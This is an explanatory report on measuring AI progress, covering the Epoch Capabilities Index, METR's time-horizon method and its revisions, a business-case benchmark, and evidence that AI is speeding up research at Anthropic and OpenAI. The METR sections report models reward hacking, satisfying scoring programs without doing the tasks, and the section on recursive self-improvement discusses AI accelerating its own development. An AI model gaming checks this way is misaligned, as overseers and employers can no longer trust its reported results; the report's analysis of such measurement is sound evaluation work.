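The capability score that Ho and colleagues used to estimate algorithmic efficiency also avoids the problem of saturation, because it links many benchmarks. A model from 2019 and one from 2025 may have no useful test in common, but models released between them share tests with both. The researchers collected 1,324 scores for 179 models. They dropped any model with three scores or fewer, because it would provide too few links.

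Their method gives each model one number, its ability (C). Each benchmark gets two numbers, a difficulty (D) and a slope (α). An S-shaped logistic curve then predicts the score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's ability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score rises as ability increases. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because a model that can answer one can probably answer most of the others.

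The fitting program starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It predicts all 1,324 scores, then adjusts the abilities, difficulties and slopes to reduce the squared errors, with a small penalty for extreme values. Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would doubling the abilities and difficulties while halving the slopes. The researchers therefore fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

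The table below applies the formula to the published abilities. The hard test is invented, with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 5. The last row adds one year of progress at the published average rate.

| Model | Ability | Predicted score on WinoGrande | Predicted score on the hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 83% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 85% | 3% |
| o1 | 2.28 | 91% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 93% | 68% |
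| One year after GPT-5 | 3.20 | 96% | 97% |

Ability rose less from o1 to GPT-5 than from GPT-4o to o1, but the score on the hard test rose by almost twice as many percentage points. Someone who saw only that test would think progress had sped up, and a year later, with the test nearly saturated, they might think it had stopped.

The formula uses neither release date nor training compute. When Ho and colleagues plotted ability against time, the best models still lay close to a straight line that rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A year's progress at this rate is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

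The method is less reliable for the newest and hardest tests. If nearly every model scores close to zero, the scores show that the test is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for these tests are probably too high.

### Has progress sped up?

Epoch AI publishes and updates a version of this scale called the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which uses larger numbers that are easier to read. The scores for the first three models below come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its page on GPT-6 Astra. The last three come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

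| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 164 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 |

By November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top of the index.

Ho and colleagues looked for a change in the rate of improvement by fitting two straight lines and having a program select the date where they met, which was April 2024. Ability rose by 0.35 units a year before that date and 0.69 afterwards, or 1.95 times as fast. Epoch AI's own article also reports that the rate increased by about 90%, to roughly 15 points a year on the index, but it relies on the same kind of data, so it isn't an independent confirmation.

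This result alone is weak evidence. When the researchers ran their detector on artificial data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average. The historical change also fell just short of their twofold threshold. They suggest using the method to flag possible accelerations that other evidence can confirm or rule out.

The models released since then are a better test, because the researchers couldn't have fitted their lines to them. GPT-4 and GPT-5 have scores on both scales, and comparing the gaps between them shows that one unit of ability equals about 23 ECI points. Starting from GPT-5, the slower pace from before April 2024 would have put the best model at about 159 by September 2026. The average pace over the whole period would have given 164, and the faster pace 167. GPT-6 Astra scored 166. The conversion is rough, since the two scales use somewhat different data,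 but the recent scores fit the faster pace much better than the slower one.

The researchers also found that a straight-line forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because reasoning models arrived just after the forecast date. Every model that later set a new record in their data was a reasoning model.

Extending the average trend to October 2028 gives an ability of about 4.4, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. Ho and colleagues converted this into the length of task a model could complete, since ability scores closely track measured time horizons. They got 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Small errors in ability change this result a lot, because an extra 0.1 units lengthens the predicted task by about 45%. The projection also assumes that the past drivers of progress will continue. A slowdown in compute would make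 it too high, and AI systems that speed up research could make it too low.

### What a point on the scale means

The zero point of the ECI is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful, and a model with an ECI of 160 isn't twice as capable as one with 80. The formula expresses these differences as changes in odds. On the invented hard test above, one extra ECI point would raise a score from 50% to about 55%, or from 97% to 97.6%, and ten points would raise it from 50% to about 90%. On WinoGrande, which has a much gentler slope, one extra point would raise a score from 50% to only 51%.

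A small lead may not mean that one model is more capable than another, especially when the models were given different tests. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change intended to better estimate this uncertainty. A Bayesian model produces a range of plausible abilities for each AI model, so researchers can estimate how likely one is to be more capable than another.

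A single overall score also doesn't show what each model is good at. GPT-6 Astra scores two points higher than Fable 5.1 overall, but Lee reports that Fable leads by 167 to 164 on software tests alone. Astra scores 170 in mathematics. Ho and colleagues had found a similar pattern among earlier models, with Claude models doing better than predicted at coding and worse at locating photographs. The overall ranking could therefore mislead a company choosing a model to write software.

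The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. Many cover mathematics and reasoning, and splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding information. The score also leaves out price and speed, and a record score does not show that a model can do an employee's job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the institute's standard for employees.

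### One fixed test of business analysis

A simpler way to compare models from different years is to give them all the same test now. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) gave four OpenAI models the same 615 questions from business-school cases. The models had to value a luxury carmaker, for example, and decide whether a hospital should promote an excellent doctor who doesn't fit its collaborative culture.

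The researchers turned each instructor's solution into a checklist, and an AI model graded the answers against it. Three people also wrote their own checklists and graded a sample of answers without seeing the AI model's scores. Standard scoring gives credit for each item on the checklist, while complete-answer scoring gives credit only if the answer covers every item.

On standard scoring, GPT-4 Turbo scored 63.9%, GPT-4.1 80.7%, GPT-5 84.9% and GPT-5.4 87.2%. The share of complete answers rose from 13.2% for GPT-4 Turbo to 47.6% for GPT-5.4. Over roughly two years, the share of missing items fell by nearly two-thirds, but the share of incomplete answers fell by only about 40%. This is a large gain for someone who needs a useful draft, but more than half of GPT-5.4's answers would still be missing something if sent without checking.

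The checklists average about 14 items. If GPT-5.4 missed items at random, it would answer only about 16% of the questions completely, so its omissions must be concentrated in certain questions. Averaged over the three leading models in the main study, the share of complete answers ranged from 25.8% in operations and service management to 82.5% in decision analysis. But subject and question type together explain only about 5% of the variation in standard scores, so a manager couldn't easily predict which answers need the most checking.

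Complete-answer scoring is stricter than many instructors would be, particularly on questions of judgement. Standard scoring can be too generous, because the grader checks the listed items and doesn't look for false claims elsewhere in the answer.

The latest gains are small. GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5 by 2.3 points on standard scoring and 1.1 on complete answers. Claude Fable 5, a much larger model that Anthropic promoted for software engineering, did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 50.9% complete answers against 49.6%. Patel and colleagues suggest that training a model for software work doesn't necessarily improve its business analysis. The test's ceiling may also limit the gains, but models haven't reached it yet. Choosing the best answer to each question from GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash would raise the standard score to 92.8%, about four points above the best single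 model.

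## Tasks measured in human working time

An employer can use test scores to rank models, but not to work out how large a task a model can complete. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

METR has about 30 staff and relies mainly on private philanthropy, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* AI companies give it free computing credits, but no money, in exchange for help testing their models. Its chart of time horizons has become so well known that investors study it for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or ending.

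A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, though it is often misread as the time a model can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each do one. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault and the worker has to remember what they have already tried.

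### How the method works

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest 66 are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Most of the others take between a minute and 30 hours. For example, fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Software marks all the tasks.

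METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours.

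Each model then attempts every task several times, with tools that let it run commands and see the results. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task, and METR now uses six. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, a run succeeds when the score reaches a threshold based on human performance.

Finally, a program fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

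Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which p is 50%. The exponent β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, doubling the task's length halves the odds of success.

The table below shows the method with invented numbers for one model and five tasks:

| Human time | Successes in 8 runs | Success rate on the fitted curve |
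|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 8 | 96% |
| 15 minutes | 6 | 83% |
| 1 hour | 4 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 17% |
| 16 hours | 0 | 4% |

The best fit has h = 1 hour and β ≈ 1.15. This model therefore has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 18 minutes, where the curve crosses 80%.

The method assumes that tasks which take people longer are also harder for models. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, praises the care that went into METR's tasks but calls this premise flawed. Human time does predict failure fairly well, however, accounting for about 80% of the variation in models' average success rates in Kwa and colleagues' results. But tasks of the same length still differ widely in how hard they are for models, so a suite that happens to contain easy ones will raise every model's horizon.

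### From two seconds to sixteen hours

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

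The values from GPT-3.5 to Opus 4.6 come from Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). Mythos Preview's result was at the upper edge of what METR could measure, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!).

Twelve hours is 21,600 times as long as two seconds, or a little over 14 doublings. That averages one doubling about every six months over the seven years between GPT-2 and Opus 4.6.

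Better recovery from mistakes explains part of the increase. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and found that in 12 of them the model had kept repeating an action that didn't work. The same problem occurred in only two of 32 failed runs by o1, although o1 was failing at harder tasks. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early.

Estimates of the doubling time depend on the years and tasks they cover. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. In January 2026 METR released a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. It had added 73, removed 15 and changed 53, often because the instructions were confusing or a model could cheat. The new suite shortened the estimated doubling times for recent years:

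| Period | Task suite | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Original | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| 2019 to late 2025 | Both, joined together | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10 times |
| Since 2024 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17 times |

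The trend since 2023 looks faster on the new suite partly because older models now score lower. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, although the models themselves had not changed. METR thinks the added tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the original ones, so the two suites measure slightly different things.

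Both suites show faster growth since 2024 than over the whole period, which agrees with the acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The two results aren't fully independent, since they cover many of the same models and both reflect the arrival of reasoning models. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of developers' compute spending. Until then, developers can increase spending on reinforcement learning much faster than their total compute budget.

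The fastest estimates are also sensitive to measurement error because they cover short periods. Between o1 and Opus 4.6, the horizon grew from 40 minutes to 12 hours in 14 months, doubling about every 3.4 months. If the true value for Opus 4.6 were six hours, the doubling time would be 4.4 months. The same error would change the doubling time much less if it were measured over the seven years since GPT-2.

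### Too few long tasks

An error of that size is quite possible. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. With a doubling time of four months, the two ends of that range are about 15 months of progress apart. Lee reports that METR's David Rein urged readers to take the organisation's warnings about noise literally.

METR needs tasks on both sides of a model's 50% point to estimate it. By early 2026, it was running out of tasks that the best models failed. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the expanded suite nearly saturated. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it also warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

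Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR has timed people on only five of them, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. Timing people on long tasks is expensive. At $150 an hour, one attempt at a 30-hour task costs $4,500 and one at a month-long task costs about $25,000, and METR needs several attempts because many fail.

When a model passes nearly every task, small statistical choices also matter more. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that prevents extreme fitted curves. The penalty tends to flatten the curve, which for a very strong model moves the 50% crossing to a longer task. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

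Cheating causes larger errors. A model may satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for this with language models, keywords and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the runs' scores.

Suppose a stronger model attempts the five tasks in the earlier example. It passes every run on the three shortest tasks and seven of eight on the four-hour task. On the 16-hour task it succeeds honestly three times, fails twice and cheats three times. The three cheating runs can roughly triple its horizon, from about 12 hours if METR counts them as failures to about 38 hours if it counts them as successes. If METR drops those runs, the horizon is about 20 hours.

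The range was even wider for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimated 11, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating. The lowest figure, which counts every cheating run as a failure, is the safest guide to how much useful work the model would have done, because an employer can't use work that only fools the scoring program. However, it could underrate a model that would have completed the task without cheating.

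### Success half the time

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written after the Mythos Preview result, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. Most employers would agree, at least for work that is hard to check. He adds that a model near the limit of what the task suite can measure at 50% success still has plenty of room to improve at 80%.

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were between a quarter and a sixth as long as 50% horizons. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at four hours. Four hours is well within the range of METR's tasks, so this figure is probably more reliable than the 50% one.

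Reliability has nevertheless improved about as fast as capability on these tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207 days. The delay between models completing a task half the time and completing it 80% of the time is therefore fairly predictable. If the 80% horizon is a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, the delay is a little over two doublings, or 16 months at the long-run pace and about nine months if the horizons double every four months.

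Many jobs need a success rate well above 80%. If the curve had a β of 1 and kept its shape, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% would reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. A few faulty tasks would also make the estimate unreliable. METR expects the trend at 99% to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, but has no direct measurements to confirm this.

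Tasks as long as a model's 50% horizon can also differ widely in how often the model succeeds at them. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Even the professionals METR hired succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at tasks of a minute or longer. This makes 50% look like a less arbitrary standard for tasks of this difficulty. It doesn't show that models are as reliable as employees, because the professionals were working on unfamiliar problems and may have had less reason to persist than an employee would.

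### Whose working time

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR took its human times from a very small and biased sample of its peers. Most of the people METR hired had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. If they were faster than typical programmers, METR's horizons are shorter than they would be if it had timed typical programmers.

METR thinks a different bias matters more. Its professionals started each task without background knowledge, while an employee usually knows the project already. To measure the effect, Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors a small set of real issues from METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. The models' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times and were lower than those predicted from the maintainers' times.

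If the same ratio held for all software work, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2 hours 24 minutes of an experienced maintainer's time. METR therefore recommends comparing a model with a new employee or freelancer who has little knowledge of the project. A company deciding whether to give a model work that its senior staff now do should use the shorter times.

METR's task lengths leave out failed human attempts, so a task looks shorter than it is when the slower people give up. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failures raised model horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were off by as much as two people typically differ, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

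The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too, and the rate of growth stays the same. The rate changes only if the errors are larger for long tasks than for short ones. ErnestScribbler suggests this could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because their quick times would make the newest models' horizons too short and the estimated growth too slow. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

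### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can mark. Witkin lists ways real work is different, drawing on the limitations that Kwa and colleagues describe in their paper. METR's tasks never involve cooperating or competing with other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes rarely have severe consequences. Automatic marking also leaves little room for judgement about what a good result is. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace large numbers of office workers.

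Kwa and colleagues tried to measure this problem by scoring their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as whether a task is novel or its surroundings change while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. But they had improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves of the suite, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. This is evidence against the idea that models are improving only on tidy exercises, but it isn't conclusive, because even METR's messiest tasks had to be ones that a program could mark.

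Automatic marking may also favour the models. Developers use the same kind of marking to train them by reinforcement learning, so METR's suite consists largely of the tasks on which current training methods help them most. When METR had the models' work judged as a whole instead of marked automatically, their performance dropped substantially.

METR's suite also covers only software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In follow-up work on other domains, METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. For example, a model with a 16-hour horizon in software might have a horizon a hundred times shorter, about ten minutes, in another field.

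How much that gap matters depends on how fast horizons grow in the weaker field. If they also double every four months, models will close a hundredfold gap in a little over two years. If they double every seven months, it will take almost four. If progress depends on automatic marking and the field has none, models might not close the gap. METR's results for other domains support the more optimistic view, but they cover only domains where it could find tasks to measure.

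METR has also tried comparing models and people by cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the person only below that budget. The measure includes the costs of labour, running the agent and computing power for experiments, and it gives credit for partial progress.

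METR's trial used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR estimated that each further 1% reduction took them about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, with much of that time going into ideas that failed. It then let six models spend up to $10,000 per run on improving an already highly optimised version. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 produced no verified improvement. The models' estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

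These are small gains for models that can do many software tasks that take people hours. Improvements in this contest are unusually hard to find because people have already found the easy ones, and METR considers its estimate of human costs very uncertain. Even so, the trial shows that an agent can be good value for a modest improvement and poor value for a large one, which a chart based on passing or failing fixed tasks can't show.

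### The update of November 2026

METR published its next major revision on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results, and press reports give the main findings. The new suite, TH2, adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones.

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, quotes The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which would make it ten times longer each year. Press reports compare this with a doubling time of four months on the original chart, but Kwa and colleagues reported about seven months there. Four months is closer to later estimates for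 recent models.

An increase from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February to 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in September would be a doubling every four months. The two figures come from different suites and are both uncertain, so the close match with METR's trend may be partly luck. But the results so far don't clearly show the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* expected. The new doubling time is longer than the 89 days from January and almost the same as the original suite's 109 days for the period since 2024.

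The results were weaker on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, which is part of its own researchers' job. Its staff scored the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

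Models seem to be getting better at designing tests. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below" it. Faisal's article on the same work reports that no model cleared the bar. The two accounts are consistent only if METR's staff wouldn't use a design that narrowly passes. Even on the more favourable reading, models went from clear failure to a borderline pass in a year, and nobody can calculate a doubling time from two verbal ratings.

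Choosing what to test, or which research idea to pursue, is a large part of improving AI systems. A model that can carry out a week of well-specified programming may still need a person to make those choices. OpenAI has found that its models do worse on tasks from its own staff than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original suite. However, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's data that horizons in real research are far shorter than METR's trend implies and growing more slowly.

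Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more open-ended tasks and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish. A person has to judge each result, and experts may disagree about which designs or arguments are good.

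## Records from inside the laboratories: is AI speeding up its own development?

Past trends in test scores and time horizons come from years when people did nearly all AI research. If AI systems now speed up the development of their own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, progress could accelerate, and forecasts that extend the old trend would be too low. Public scores would show this acceleration late, because companies use their newest models internally for months before releasing them. The best evidence is in the companies' own records, and the companies decide how much to publish.

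Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how the company's work has changed. In its first years, people wrote all the code. From 2023 they copied short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 agents edited whole files. Agents now run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, which Anthropic does not date, models would build and train their successors.

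### How the loop could sustain itself

A better model helps researchers write code and run experiments, so the next improvement should arrive sooner. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further one usually takes more work. In a summary for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham describe a paper that models both effects to examine whether the feedback could be strong enough to keep progress accelerating by itself.

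In a simplified model, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes research g times as fast, because a company can run more AI researchers on the same chips. Each doubling also takes d times as much research as the one before. It therefore takes d/g times as long, so progress keeps speeding up only if g is larger than d. The numbers below are invented, and the first doubling always takes 12 months.

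| Extra work per doubling (d) | Gain in research speed (g) | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2 times | 9 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months |
| 1.5 times | 1.4 times | 12.9 months | 13.8 months | 14.8 months |
| 3 times | 2 times | 18 months | 27 months | 41 months |

In the first row, the formula gives an unlimited number of doublings within four years. In practice something would stop this, such as a lack of chips or the limits of better algorithms, but progress could be extremely fast before then. In the second row, AI still speeds up research with every doubling, but not by enough to offset the growing difficulty.

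The gain in research speed could be small even if AI does most of the work. Even if AI did half of a project instantly, the project would still take half as long if people did the rest at their old speed. Experiments also need chips, and faster programming doesn't make a training run finish sooner. Evidence that AI has sped up research is therefore not enough to show that the loop of AI speeding up its own development can sustain itself.

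### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In the most detailed outside investigation, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff examined how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models, staff numbers, spending on agents, and figures for training compute and algorithmic efficiency.

METR published its findings on 5 November. Its main result is that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Drawing on other evidence as well, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

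METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but considers this figure very uncertain. If Anthropic's old pace is 1 and its new pace is 1.9, then by that estimate AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without help from AI, the company would have been improving at about 1.18 times its old pace, so AI would have made its progress about 1.6 times as fast.

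Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR called these polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, someone who does 55% of their work 12 times as fast, and the rest at the old speed, finishes all of it only about twice as fast.

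METR (2026) had raised similar doubts in a May review of Anthropic's February risk report. It concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all the research itself.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. In return for giving METR access, Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to publish its conclusions and to disclose how much they depended on the missing material. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers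 go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public version understated the acceleration. This makes it unlikely that METR simply told Anthropic what it wanted to hear, though Anthropic still chose what the public could see.

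### Other explanations for the acceleration

One objection is that Anthropic made a single large jump with its Mythos models and then returned to its old pace. Suppose a company's index score normally rises by 15 points a year and one unusually good model adds another 10. After a year the company has gained 25 points, and its progress looks 1.7 times as fast as before. If it gains the usual 15 points the next year, its average pace over the two years is 1.3 times the old one.

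Estimates for Anthropic have risen instead. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi traces them from at least 1.5 in the notes on Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in the notes on Claude Haiku 5.5, and then to METR's 1.9, which includes newer internal models. He concedes that someone could still argue for a single jump from the released models alone. The internal models make that view much harder to defend, but the last three finished training between July and October, so they cover only a few months.

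**Catching up** is a more serious problem. Naam argues that Anthropic began behind its rivals and that much of its acceleration came from closing the gap. A company that is behind can adopt methods that others have already shown to work. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger.

The public scores support this objection. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 15 points a year, close to the pace since 2024. If Anthropic had started level with OpenAI and then improved at twice that pace for a year, it would be about 15 points ahead, but in November the two companies' models were together at the top of the index. Anthropic must therefore have started behind, improved unusually slowly in the earlier period, or gained much of its lead in models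 it hasn't released. Either of the first two possibilities would make METR's result a poor guide to the industry.

Naam also reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute, because companies can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. Part of the disagreement may be about accounting, since paying for more hours of agent work counts as both more spending and more use of AI. Naam says their analysis doesn't show how much of the gain came from AI.

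OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also attributes his company's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki wants the industry to slow down, which would give him a reason to emphasise automation instead.

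OpenAI's pretraining results are consistent with his account but can't confirm it. In November the company published perplexity figures, which measure how well its models predict a fixed sample of its internal code. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was little better at this than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and that the models from GPT-5.3 onwards improved a great deal. This would mean that most of OpenAI's progress before 2026 came from the training that follows pretraining, and that pretraining has now begun to contribute again. More compute, better human ideas and help from AI could each have caused the recent improvement. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI and compute, suspects that the shape of the perplexity curve may come from the way OpenAI measured it.

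METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, gives reasons why progress could be slower or faster than the index indicates. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other work. But some growth rates have recently risen further, and the index has sometimes understated how much a new model could do in practice.

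METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would stop progress at Anthropic over the following 12 months, but its view changed several times as it learned more. The claim that AI has already sped up Anthropic's research is better supported than the claim that this will lead to further speed-ups. METR's interviewees reported that AI mostly helps researchers and rarely makes important contributions alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that AI can't yet build its own successor but may be able to "in the near future", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

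### How much of OpenAI's research agents can do

OpenAI has published more about its agents' daily work. On 6 September it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a minimum success rate. In the same report, OpenAI said that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

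The second report, on 18 November, counts tasks that agents completed on their own. Besides the doubling from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, OpenAI reports that completion of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35% between March and October. Task lengths are estimates of how long a person would need.

Results differ widely between types of work:

| Type of work | Success without help |
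|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

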